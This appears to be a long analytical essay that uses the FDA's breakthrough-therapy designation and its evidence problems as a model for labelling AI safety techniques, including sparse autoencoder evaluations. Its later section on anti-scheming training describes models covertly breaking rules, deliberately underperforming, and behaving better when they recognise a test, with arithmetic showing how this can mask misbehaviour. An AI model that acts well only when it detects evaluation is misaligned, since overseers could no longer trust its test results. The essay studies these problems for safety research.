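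Olaratumab's apparent survival gain shrank from almost 12 months in the first trial to less than one in the later trial. Patients on olaratumab lived about six months less than in the first trial, and patients on doxorubicin alone lived five months longer. So the drug had looked good in the first trial partly because the comparison group did badly.

Tap and colleagues could not attribute the difference between the two trials to any single cause. Everyone in the first trial knew who was getting the drug. Patients on doxorubicin alone could switch to olaratumab when their cancer worsened, and if olaratumab did nothing, the switch may have delayed a treatment that would have helped. Sarcoma also includes more than 50 diseases, so two trials can easily enroll different mixtures of them.

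William Tap, who led both trials, said in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *What Can Be Learned from a Negative Clinical Trial?* (2019) that nearly three-quarters of new cancer drugs fail in phase 3. Failure after accelerated approval is much less common. He and his colleagues think the case shows why such approvals are useful, because patients could try a promising drug while researchers quickly checked whether it worked. The drug added few serious side effects, and it was being withdrawn two and a half years after approval.

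That is a fair defence, but it depends on the second trial having been nearly ready. People still took a drug that didn't work, and this has happened with other drugs too. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, received cancer drugs under accelerated approval up to the end of 2020. Of these, 30,374 took them for uses that were later withdrawn. About 143,000 took them for uses that later won full approval, so early access also helped many people. The figures include drugs without the breakthrough designation.

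### Why striking early results tend to shrink

Even without bias, later trials would show smaller effects on average, because the FDA selects drugs that did unusually well in small early trials. Small trials measure a drug's effect imprecisely, so luck makes some drugs look better than they are and others worse, and the lucky ones are more likely to be chosen.

Suppose that 100 drugs each extend median survival by exactly three months. Small trials give results that scatter around three months, with a standard deviation of four. A regulator picks every drug whose trial shows a gain of at least eight months. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 11 drugs will qualify, and their average measured gain will be about ten months. When researchers retest those 11 in large trials, the average will fall back to three months, even though the drugs haven't changed and the small trials were run properly.

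Requiring a larger measured gain doesn't solve this. If the regulator required ten months instead of eight, about four drugs would qualify, with an average measured gain of nearly 12 months, but their true gain would still be three months. Larger trials do help, because with four times as many patients, the scatter would halve and fewer than one drug in a hundred would appear to offer eight months.

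Drugs vary in how well they work, so choosing those with the best early results favors better drugs as well as luckier trials. This is presumably why designated drugs do somewhat better than others. But the early results for a chosen drug will usually overstate its benefit, and a spectacular result from a small trial deserves the most suspicion.

Olaratumab's first trial estimated that the drug reduced the risk of death by between 21% and 66%, but the larger trial found no reduction. Chance alone would rarely mislead a single trial that badly. But companies run many small trials, and the few that most overstate a drug's benefit are among the most likely to attract a regulator's attention. Researchers also measure several outcomes in each trial, and every extra outcome is another chance of an impressive result. Small trials without randomisation or blinding also introduce bias, which Michaeli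 and colleagues warn can exaggerate a treatment's benefits.

### How many labelled candidates would really work?

Exaggeration matters less if the labelled candidates at least do work. How many of them do depends on three quantities:

- *p* is the share of all candidates that really work.
- *s* is the detection rate, the share of working candidates that get the label.
- *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of candidates that don't work but get the label anyway.

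Out of *N* candidates, *pN* work, and *spN* of those get the label. The other *(1 − p)N* don't work, and *f(1 − p)N* of those get it too. Dividing the working candidates that have the label by all the candidates that have it, and cancelling *N*, gives the share of labelled candidates that really work:

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose 20 out of 100 AI safety techniques work. If early tests detect 80% of those, 16 working techniques get the label. If the tests also wrongly pass 20% of the 80 that don't work, another 16 get it, so half of the 32 labelled techniques work. With a false-positive rate of 40%, the tests wrongly pass 32, and only a third of the 48 labelled techniques work. The table shows other cases.

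| Techniques that work (*p*) | Detection rate (*s*) | False-positive rate (*f*) | Labelled, out of 100 | Share of labelled that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 32 | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 48 | 33% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 36 | 56% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 24 | 67% |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 26 | 31% |

Even a test that never missed a working technique would raise the share of labels that go to working techniques only from 50% to 56%, while halving the false positives would raise it to 67%. Most candidates in this example don't work, so false positives affect the share more than missed techniques do. The last row shows that the label can also become less reliable if weaker techniques enter the pool, even when the tests stay the same.

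A false-positive rate of 20% is plausible. The significance threshold in olaratumab's first trial gave a useless drug about a one in ten chance of appearing to delay the cancer, before allowing for bias or the other outcomes measured. AI tests have further sources of false positives. Anyone running a label would have to guess at all three quantities at first.

The FDA seems to do better than the first row of the table. If 20% of candidates worked and the agency detected 80% of them, its false-positive rate would have to be about 8% for 72% of designated drugs to work. This estimate is rough, since approval doesn't prove that a drug works and sponsors choose which drugs to put forward. But the FDA turns down most requests, and the non-cancer drugs it accepts have usually been through a randomised trial. We shouldn't expect a similar record from a label for AI techniques that accepted weaker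 evidence.

A second test can separate most of the labelled techniques that work from those that don't. Suppose the 32 in the first example go through a confirmatory test that passes 90% of those that work and 5% of those that don't. On average, about 14 working techniques and one that doesn't work will pass, so about 95% of those that pass will work. This holds only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. If both tests use the same flawed measure, a technique that wrongly passed the first will probably pass the second as well.

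## Does a disclaimer correct what people read into the word?

In ordinary English, a breakthrough has already happened, but the FDA uses the word for drugs that may turn out to be much better than existing treatments, and a fair number turn out not to be. In the best-known experiment, a sentence explaining what the designation means corrected a false belief in roughly one reader in six. There is much less evidence that disclaimers change people's overall opinion of a drug, and the FDA doesn't seem to have a standard disclaimer for the designation.

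### What the FDA has said about the name

Accounts of the programme sometimes say the FDA does not intend the name to imply that a drug is a real breakthrough or has good evidence behind it. This is a fair reading of the law, but it does not appear to be an official statement. Congress's definition contains hedges ("preliminary", "may demonstrate") but no comment on the name. The FDA answers 24 questions on its question-and-answer page, about things like deadlines and templates, but none about what a patient should conclude from the word.

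The closest formal wording is accurate, but it is in documents for companies and FDA staff, which few patients will read. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA tells sponsors that the standard for designation is not the standard for approval, and warns that some designated drugs will disappoint. It repeats that warning in its 2022 draft guidance on rescission. *Good Review Practice* (2024), an FDA manual for reviewers, states that a designation does not guarantee approval.

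But the FDA also writes in the 2014 guidance that a designated drug will usually have a "large" effect compared with existing treatments. It was explaining why a breakthrough drug's trials can be shorter, and it added that the drug must still meet the full standard for approval. A company could still quote the line as official support for the everyday meaning of "breakthrough."

The FDA came closest to a public disclaimer in April 2016, after researchers had found that both consumers and doctors misunderstood the term. Richard Moscicki, a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, answered questions about it in a two-part post on the agency's website. He wrote that the public often assumes these drugs have been "conclusively shown to be a major game-changing advance", according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Clarifies Criteria for Breakthrough Therapy Designation Amid Confusion*. The FDA means that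 they have the potential to become one. Applied Clinical Trials' *Breakthrough Program Generates Optimism and Concerns* quotes his warning that drugs which "look really good" in early trials may "fail to deliver on the promise".

Moscicki also wrote, "Perhaps we should have used the term 'potential breakthrough'," as quoted in Fierce Pharma's *'Breakthrough' confusion prompts FDA to explain its terms*. He suspected that journalists would have dropped "potential" anyway.

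The post was one official's explanation, and it didn't change the name or the rules for using it. The name seems to have come from the FDA. In the Fierce Pharma story, reposted in full by NovaMedica (2016), a spokeswoman says that Janet Woodcock remembers suggesting "breakthrough" in the agency's early discussions. Congress then wrote the word into law, so the FDA can't drop it without new legislation.

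### What the word adds to the facts

Tamar Krishnamurti of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues measured the word's effect in *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015). They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website that pays people to do small tasks, and had each read a short news item about a new drug for advanced lung cancer. The researchers invented the drug's name but took the facts from an FDA press release about a real breakthrough drug. Doyle, in *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public*, lists some of them: tumours shrank in about half of the patients, the effect lasted seven months, and the side effects included diarrhoea, nausea and vomiting. The FDA had approved the drug because it shrank tumours, which did not show whether it helped people live longer.

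The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the item. One gave only the facts. It included a short definition of the designation but not its name, according to the study's registry entry, Dartmouth Health's *FDA "Breakthrough Drugs"*. Another version called the drug "promising", and a third called it a "breakthrough". The last two also called it a breakthrough but added a disclaimer. One disclaimer said that the drug's continued approval "may be contingent" on further trials, which is the language the FDA uses in drug labelling, and the other said that it "is contingent" on them.

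The table gives the results for the three versions without a disclaimer, as AJMC, a managed-care journal, reported them.

| Version of the news item | Rated the drug "very" or "completely" effective | Called the evidence "strong" or "extremely strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 11% | 43% |
| Facts plus "promising" | 23% | 59% |
| Facts plus "breakthrough" | 25% | 63% |

All three groups read the same facts about the drug, so the word itself must have raised the drug's ratings. The size of the effect is less certain, because with roughly 120 people in each group, the 14-point rise in the first column is compatible with a true effect of about 4 to 24 points. More than four in ten people in the facts-only group called the evidence strong, so the word added to optimism that was already there.

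"Promising" affected readers almost as much as "breakthrough", although it sounds more modest. The experiment didn't test Moscicki's "potential breakthrough", but the result is a bad sign for that phrase, because readers seem to respond to milder praise too.

The disclaimers did reduce one specific mistake. Of the people who read the plain "breakthrough" version, 31% wrongly believed that the drug had been proven to save lives. With a disclaimer, 10% to 16% believed this, a reduction of about half to two-thirds. The groups were too small for the six-point gap to show whether "is contingent" works better than "may be contingent". Participants also answered the questions right after reading a short text, which is close to the best case for any disclaimer.

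Sources differ on how many people took part. AJMC gives 597, while the enrolment field in Dartmouth Health's registry entry gives 458. The figure of 597 is almost certainly right, because the description in the same registry entry mentions a sample of 600 and Doyle's report gives "almost 600". The enrolment field is probably out of date or a mistake.

### The choice between two drugs

The most quoted result comes from a separate question put to all participants. They had to imagine having a potentially deadly condition and choose between two newly approved drugs. One was described only as "a 'breakthrough' drug". The other had shown some early promise but had "not been shown to improve survival or disease-related symptoms". The second description is roughly what the FDA's term means, yet 92% chose the first drug.

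This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one of the two drugs came with a caveat. People may have been drawn to the word "breakthrough", put off by the bad news about the other drug, or both. Even someone who knew the FDA's definition could sensibly pick the breakthrough drug, since it may have been shown to lengthen life and the question ruled this out for the other drug. The result also doesn't show that disclaimers fail, because nobody was offered a "breakthrough" drug with the caveat attached. If anything, it suggests that a blunt caveat puts people off.

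Aaron Kesselheim of Brigham and Women's Hospital and his colleagues gave doctors a similar choice in a survey published in 2016. They contacted a random sample of 1,148 internists and specialists in endocrinology, haematology and infectious diseases, and 692 replied. *Physicians Lack Understanding of What ‘Breakthrough’ Designation Means, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2016) reports that 94% preferred the breakthrough drug and describes the two drugs as identical. But the wording given in *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards* (Deak) has the same imbalance as in the consumer study.

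When asked directly, more than three-quarters of the doctors said that when the FDA calls a drug a breakthrough, there is high-quality evidence that it is more effective than existing treatments. 52% thought that a drug needed randomised trials to earn the designation. The FDA has never required them for this, although most of the non-cancer drugs it designated in 2017–2019 had them. Doctors who misunderstand the designation in this way can't correct patients who make a similar mistake.

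A later survey suggests that knowing the rule is not enough to correct what people read into the word. Herink, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, put the same questions to clinical pharmacists and got 226 replies. Two-thirds knew that the designation requires only preliminary evidence, and 78% got at least two of the three questions about evidence right, compared with 46% of the doctors surveyed earlier. Yet 63% were fairly or very certain that an approved breakthrough drug is a major advance over existing treatments. Given a choice between two drugs, 88.5% chose the breakthrough drug, though Herink and colleagues call that choice a "false dilemma".

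Fewer than one in ten of the pharmacists contacted replied, so the exact percentages may not mean much. But most of those who replied believed that a designated drug was a major advance, even though they knew how little evidence the designation requires. Evidence from cancer suggests that designated drugs, once approved, are slightly better than average, so it is reasonable to expect a slightly better drug but not a major advance.

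### Who is the label for?

Richard Pazdur replied that the critics had mistaken the designation's purpose. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Pushes Back Against Critics*, he said it exists to help the agency and the sponsor communicate and is not a tool for investors.

This is right about what the designation does. A sponsor gets meetings and advice, and neither requires the public to have an opinion about the drug. But in that case the programme didn't need an exciting name, and the FDA has also used the name in public. Krishnamurti and her colleagues found that all the FDA's announcements of approvals for breakthrough-designated drugs used the word "breakthrough", and almost half also used "promising". Before approval, the FDA's confidentiality rule leaves companies to announce the designation, and they write for investors and patients as well as the agency.

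Krishnamurti told Doyle that the FDA has to say "breakthrough" because Congress made it the official term, but that it does not have to say "promising". Steven Woloshin of Dartmouth, who worked on both the consumer study and the survey of doctors, wanted the FDA to drop "breakthrough" too. He called it a marketing term, and said in the story that NovaMedica reposted that part of the FDA's job is "to regulate advertising, not participate in it". He did not object to the programme itself, and said in Fierce Pharma's *What does 'breakthrough' mean to docs and consumers* that speeding up drugs for serious conditions was a good thing, provided that the FDA maintained its standards and was transparent.

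Interviews with patients suggest another reason to worry about the name. For *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) spoke to 30 women in the US who had been diagnosed with breast cancer. Few of them knew that the FDA has different routes to approval. They were most willing to accept uncertainty about a new drug if they had no other treatment left, or if the drug seemed likely to transform their prospects. One woman with metastatic cancer said that if a drug was "really going to be a breakthrough", people should push harder to get it approved.

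So these patients sensibly accepted weaker evidence when the likely benefit was very large. By calling a drug a "breakthrough", the FDA tells them that the benefit is very large while the evidence for this is still weak. A patient who takes the word at face value may therefore relax her standards because of the claim that most needs checking.

The women relied heavily on their doctors to deal with uncertainty, but doctors often don't tell patients about it. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* reports a survey which found that fewer than half of physicians tell patients when a drug's approval was based on a surrogate measure. At least a third did not consider this relevant.

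### Which disclaimers work?

Most research on disclaimers concerns drugs already on sale, especially those with accelerated approval. These drugs are a reasonable guide to breakthrough-designated ones, because both have good early results but are not yet known to benefit patients.

The FDA tested two disclosures on a website for a made-up drug. One said, in the technical language of drug labelling, that "an improvement in survival or disease-related symptoms has not been established." The other said that researchers "do not know if [Drug X] helps people live longer or feel better". Some participants saw no disclosure. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval Disclosures on Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Websites* (2022) describes preliminary results in which the plain version helped people understand the drug's status, but overall understanding was low.

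Tests of television advertisements were more encouraging. The FDA showed people advertisements for fictional cancer drugs that reported results on measures such as tumour response. Viewers often concluded that the drug helped patients live longer, whatever the measure was. When the advertisement stated outright that the result did not demonstrate a survival benefit, people were up to three times as likely to answer correctly that the effect on survival was unknown (Brown and Hanson, 2023, *FDA Studies Foreshadow Potential Changes to Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising*). That figure was the best result rather than the typical one.

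Disclaimers have less effect on doctors. In *Physician Interpretation of Data of Uncertain Clinical Utility*, Boudewyns, O'Donoghue and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,531 physicians in all. Each saw a two-page sales leaflet for a fictional cancer drug, with a graph of results too weak to support firm conclusions. Some leaflets had a caption under the graph explaining its limitations in technical or plain language. Some of these also had a box above the graph saying that the information was of "uncertain clinical utility" and that doctors should interpret it cautiously. A control group saw neither the caption nor the box.

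The researchers measured five things in each experiment, which makes 15 chances for disclosures to do better than no disclosure. They clearly did so in three:

- In one experiment, physicians who saw a disclosure answered 3.4 out of five questions about the data correctly, compared with 2.7 in the control group.
- In another, 44% recognised that the data did not clearly translate into a benefit for patients, compared with 31%. More than half still got this wrong.
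- In the remaining one, physicians became slightly less confident that the drug had improved the outcome shown in the graph. Their average rating fell from 4.55 to 4.25 on a six-point scale.

None of the disclosures changed how beneficial the physicians thought the drug would be. People can learn about the evidence without revising their opinion of the drug, as in the survey of pharmacists, where most knew the rule about evidence and still expected a major advance.

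The box above the graph is a weak kind of disclaimer because it tells doctors to be cautious without telling them what is wrong. Interviews with doctors about off-label prescribing (using a drug for a purpose the FDA hasn't approved) suggest that details matter. In *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses*, more than three-quarters said they would not prescribe the drug, or would be less likely to, after reading specific findings that counted against the use. Slightly fewer than half said so after reading a general statement that unfavourable data might exist. The difference is large, though what doctors say in an interview may not match what they prescribe. Some of the difference also comes from the facts rather than the phrasing, since specific bad news should put doctors off more than the possibility of bad news.

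A disclaimer can also describe a drug's approval status in detail without telling patients how strong the evidence is. Lawmakers have proposed a new "conditional approval" for drugs that meet a lower standard of evidence. Their draft notice tells patients that the FDA has conditionally approved the drug for a limited population, that the drug "has not received full approval", and that the FDA may withdraw the conditional approval at short notice. Craven (2026) reports in *Study* that after researchers showed this text to 1,597 cancer survivors, 56% believed that the drug had been extensively tested for efficacy, and only 12% believed that it had not. A similar majority, 58%, thought that it would probably control their cancer.

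Everyone in the survey was given the notice, so the survey can't show how many people the notice helped. But the result is easy to understand, because the notice describes the drug's legal status. A patient would have to know how the FDA works to infer that nobody has yet shown that the drug is effective. A statement that a breakthrough designation "is not an approval" and "may be rescinded" would have the same fault.

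The survey also found that offering unproven drugs could make people less willing to join clinical trials. When no conditionally approved drug was available, 56% of the survivors said they would be likely to join a trial, compared with 37% when such a drug was available. A breakthrough designation alone doesn't put a drug on sale, so it shouldn't have this effect directly. But a provisional status that gives people access to something can make it harder to run the trial that would show whether it works.

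### The cost of being blunt

Companies have a self-interested reason to dislike plain disclaimers, but their objection also has some merit. One comment submitted to the FDA argued that telling people nobody knows whether a drug helps them "live longer or feel better" could frighten them away from a treatment they need. Some readers may well take "we don't know if it works" to mean "it doesn't work". That would often be a mistake too, because most accelerated approvals of breakthrough-designated cancer drugs have not been withdrawn.

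In response to the objection, the FDA planned another experiment, with 400 participants, in which some versions would leave out the sentence about unknown benefits. It also planned to repeat its website test with 630 cancer survivors and caregivers, who have more at stake than the general public and may know more about cancer drugs.

*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review of how drug information reaches doctors and patients, cites studies in which stating uncertainty slightly reduced people's trust in particular numbers but did not necessarily reduce their trust in the source. The review suggests showing gaps in the evidence, for instance as empty cells in a standard table. For a new cancer drug with no survival data, the survival row would be blank. A company would find it harder to reword a blank cell than a sentence of small print.

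A well-worded disclaimer can't help if companies leave it out. An analysis of websites for drugs with accelerated approval, cited by the FDA, found that 27% did not disclose that the approval was accelerated. Of the disclosures, 68% mentioned that important outcomes were unknown and 47% mentioned that further trials were needed, so only about half of all the websites told visitors that important outcomes were unknown. Four-fifths of the disclosures used at least some medical language, although physicians preferred the plain version in all three of Boudewyns and colleagues' experiments, and the public presumably needs it more than they do.

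The evidence on wording is fairly consistent: the most useful disclaimer names the outcome that matters and says plainly that nobody knows whether the drug improves it. In a favourable setting, such a disclaimer can correct perhaps 15 to 20 in every hundred readers on that one point, and fewer if they are doctors looking at a sales leaflet. Much less is known about placement. The FDA's website experiment varied the size, colour and position of the disclosure, but the preliminary results cover only the wording. A disclaimer should probably appear wherever the word "breakthrough" does, since readers of a press release won't look up the FDA's guidance to sponsors.

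None of these studies shows that a disclaimer cancels the boost that the word "breakthrough" gives a drug's reputation. For an AI safety technique, a disclaimer such as "nobody has tested this filter on the current model" might stop some customers from believing that someone had, but they could still think the filter must be very good.

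## What would count as early evidence for an AI safety technique?

Anyone writing a disclaimer like that must first decide how to test the filter properly. The FDA's criteria for designation are a useful template. Naming a serious harm and choosing an existing method for comparison are fairly easy. Measuring the outcome is much harder, and researchers have no rule for how many models a technique should work on before they take the results seriously.

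### The FDA's test in AI terms

| Part of the FDA's test | AI counterpart | Is there an agreed standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious condition | A named harm, such as help with making a weapon | Partly, since researchers already sort risks by type |
| Existing therapy | The best method that developers use or could cheaply use | No official list, but a panel could pick one |
| Clinically significant endpoint | A test result that predicts real harm | No |
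| Preliminary clinical evidence | Results on working models | No rule for which models or how many |
| Substantial improvement | A large gain over the comparison method | No threshold, as at the FDA |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's four categories of harm from AI. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do damage. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The other two are honest mistakes and "structural" harms, which arise when many people and systems interact and no single one is at fault. A technique can help with one category and do nothing for the others, so a label "for AI risk" would be too broad to tell readers much, as would an FDA designation "for illness".

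The FDA can usually look up the approved treatments to compare a new drug against. No regulator approves AI safety techniques, so choosing the comparison takes more judgement. The natural comparison is whatever developers already do, plus any easy alternative, such as telling the model in its instructions how to behave.

The comparison with drugs is weakest on endpoints. Nobody can run a trial that counts terrorist attacks, so every measure is a surrogate for real harm. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring how far testers get when they try to misuse a model without causing real damage. A determined criminal might try much harder than the testers, so they propose giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences. This is sensible, but it can't show how much of a reduction in real harm a given score represents. AI has caused too few disasters for anyone to validate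 a test score the way trials validated blood pressure as a surrogate.

It is also unclear what corresponds to a patient. A researcher who puts 1,000 questions to one model has a large sample of questions but only one model, rather like a doctor who measures one patient's blood pressure 1,000 times. Suppose a technique's effect varies between models with standard deviation *τ*, and each question adds random variation with standard deviation *σ*. If researchers test *m* models drawn at random, with *n* questions each, the standard error of the average effect is

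$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn}}$$

Extra questions shrink only the second term. If *τ* is 10 percentage points and *σ* is 50, testing two models with 1,000 questions each gives a standard error of 7.2 points. Asking ten times as many questions lowers it only to 7.1, but testing eight models instead of two halves it to 3.6. Most of the studies below used one or two models.

### Sparse autoencoders: a label granted and lost?

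A language model works by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. Researchers would like to read concepts such as deception directly from these numbers, but each one seemed to be involved in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle them. It converts a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *z*, in which almost every entry is zero, and then uses *z* to rebuild the original. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the quantity that training minimises as

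$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt list *x̂* is from the original. The second counts the non-zero entries in *z*, weighted by *λ*. Each entry of *z* is called a "feature". Ideally, one feature becomes active when the text is about baseball and rarely otherwise, and a researcher can make the model talk about baseball by turning that feature up, which is called steering.

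Papers from Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 won sparse autoencoders a large following. The interpretability company Goodfire built a product on the method, and its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* presents a desktop interface for adjusting a model's features. There was real early evidence for the method, since many features were readable and turning them up or down changed what a model wrote. But the field lacked a large comparison with simpler methods.

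*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) is a benchmark for methods that steer a model's answers towards a concept or detect the concept in text. It uses 500 concepts and two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models from Google. For steering, another AI model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. For detection, the score is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one that doesn't, so guessing would get 0.5.

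| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling or asking the model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Light retraining (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

"Difference in means", one of the simplest such methods, scored highest at detection. It averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the direction to look for or push along. Sparse autoencoders did much better when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the features, which suggests that the automatic descriptions of the features partly caused the low score. But counting words did nearly as well. AI-written test passages tend to contain telltale words,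 so the detection test may have been easy.

Two months later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with "jailbreaks" (wordings that trick a model into complying). They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector based on a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't even fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

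Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Sparse autoencoders sometimes did better than simple methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. The team's follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, argues that newer autoencoders had become better at rebuilding activations, the surrogate that developers were optimising, but that this may be a poor guide to whether they help with anything else. Surrogate measures for cancer drugs can have the same problem.

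Commenters on the DeepMind post objected to these tests, arguing that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might perform worse than a probe, because a probe is trained on exactly the distinction it has to make. The objection is fair, but one of the researchers replied that their change of mind was also based on other failed applications, known faults in the method and a shortage of convincing successes.

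In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen reported better steering results for sparse autoencoders. They matched features to the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each. Sparse autoencoders came close to the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for light retraining, though telling the model in words still worked better. The two scores come from different sets of concepts, and the new concepts may have been easier, since telling the model in words also scored higher on them than it had in AxBench. The result shows that good features can steer a model, but it isn't a fair comparison with retraining.

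Meanwhile, other researchers questioned whether sparse autoencoders were needed. The method became popular because individual neurons, the units of the network, seemed unreadable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence that neurons are tangled. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which had retired its sparse autoencoder interface that February.

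A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that a model could work almost normally with only its most active neurons. Keeping about 8% of the model's neurons on each word or word fragment raised its prediction error by 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this figure came from one model. Inneratom-ai tried 23 models and found that larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. It is unclear whether the share or the number matters more to a person trying to follow what a model is doing.

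Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme, published in November 2026, is encouraging but mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This work used open models, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the Goodfire findings apply to models with secret designs.

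Suppose a labelling body had been running since early 2024. By the middle of that year, an enthusiastic panel would probably have given sparse autoencoders a label for understanding and controlling models. A panel that followed the FDA's test would have asked how they compared with prompting. Nobody could have answered that until January 2025, at which point the panel should have refused a label for steering. If the enthusiastic panel had already granted its label, it would have had good reason to rescind it by March 2025, less than a year later.

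The neuron research wouldn't have been a good reason, because the FDA doesn't count an unproven rival treatment as an existing therapy and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Linear probes and written instructions would have been better reasons, since developers could already use both with few resources.

A narrower label, covering only debugging, might have lasted longer. Smith and colleagues found sparse autoencoders useful for debugging because they revealed that harmful and harmless requests in the team's own data differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets. A detector could have learned those differences instead of harmful intent. However, Kantamneni and colleagues got similar debugging results from simpler methods. The DeepMind team cut back its work on the technique without abandoning it, and a reasonable panel might similarly have narrowed the label without withdrawing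 it.

### Training models not to act covertly

The evidence for a technique that OpenAI and Apollo Research tested looks much more like the results behind a breakthrough drug. Apollo tests AI models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to consider written rules against such behaviour before acting.

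They then ran 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 scenarios, that they had designed to differ from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This was a good comparison because it measured each model against an earlier version of itself. A fall of about 97% should qualify as a "substantial improvement" in AI safety.

However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they seemed to be in a test. This evaluation awareness matters because a model may behave well only when it detects signs of a test. When the researchers made a model more aware of being tested, covert actions became rarer, and when they made it less aware, covert actions became more common. They therefore couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of the improvement.

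Some simple arithmetic shows how much damage this could do. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test. Let *r*₁ be its rate of covert actions in those runs and *r*₀ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

$$a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, but does so 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 35% of tests, the measured rate of covert action is 13%. If training only raises the share of tests it recognises to 98%, the measured rate falls to 0.4%, even though the model still acts covertly 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test. The 13% and 0.4% are the real figures for o3 before and after training.

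The inputs are invented, and nothing in the study suggests the truth is this bad. The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal the researchers had given it earlier, though they still found some misbehaviour when they looked harder. But the headline result is consistent with both an honest model and one that is good at spotting tests. Blinding guards against a milder version of this problem in drug trials, but it is harder to stop a model from noticing that a scenario looks artificial.

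Early evidence for a technique like this should therefore include the rate of covert actions in runs where the model shows no sign of recognising the test. In 2025 researchers could look for those signs in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team now prioritises methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

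I would give the OpenAI and Apollo technique a provisional label and state the problem of evaluation awareness next to it. The effect was large, the tests were varied, and the researchers looked for and reported the main flaw in their own result. The evidence is limited to two models from one company, but the FDA has granted designations based on less evidence than this.

### When a better model looks like a safer one

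The OpenAI and Apollo study compared each model with and without the safety technique. Companies more often compare a new model with an old one, which makes it easy to mistake general progress for the effect of a safety technique.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how closely safety benchmark results tracked general capability across dozens of models. They measured capability by combining each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score. Many of the safety benchmarks tracked this score closely, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

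Suppose a company releases a new model that also uses a new safety technique, and the safety score rises from 60 to 75. If the new model's capability score is 20 points higher, and each capability point normally adds 0.7 to the safety score, then the capability gain alone would account for 14 of the 15 points. The technique may have contributed the remaining point.

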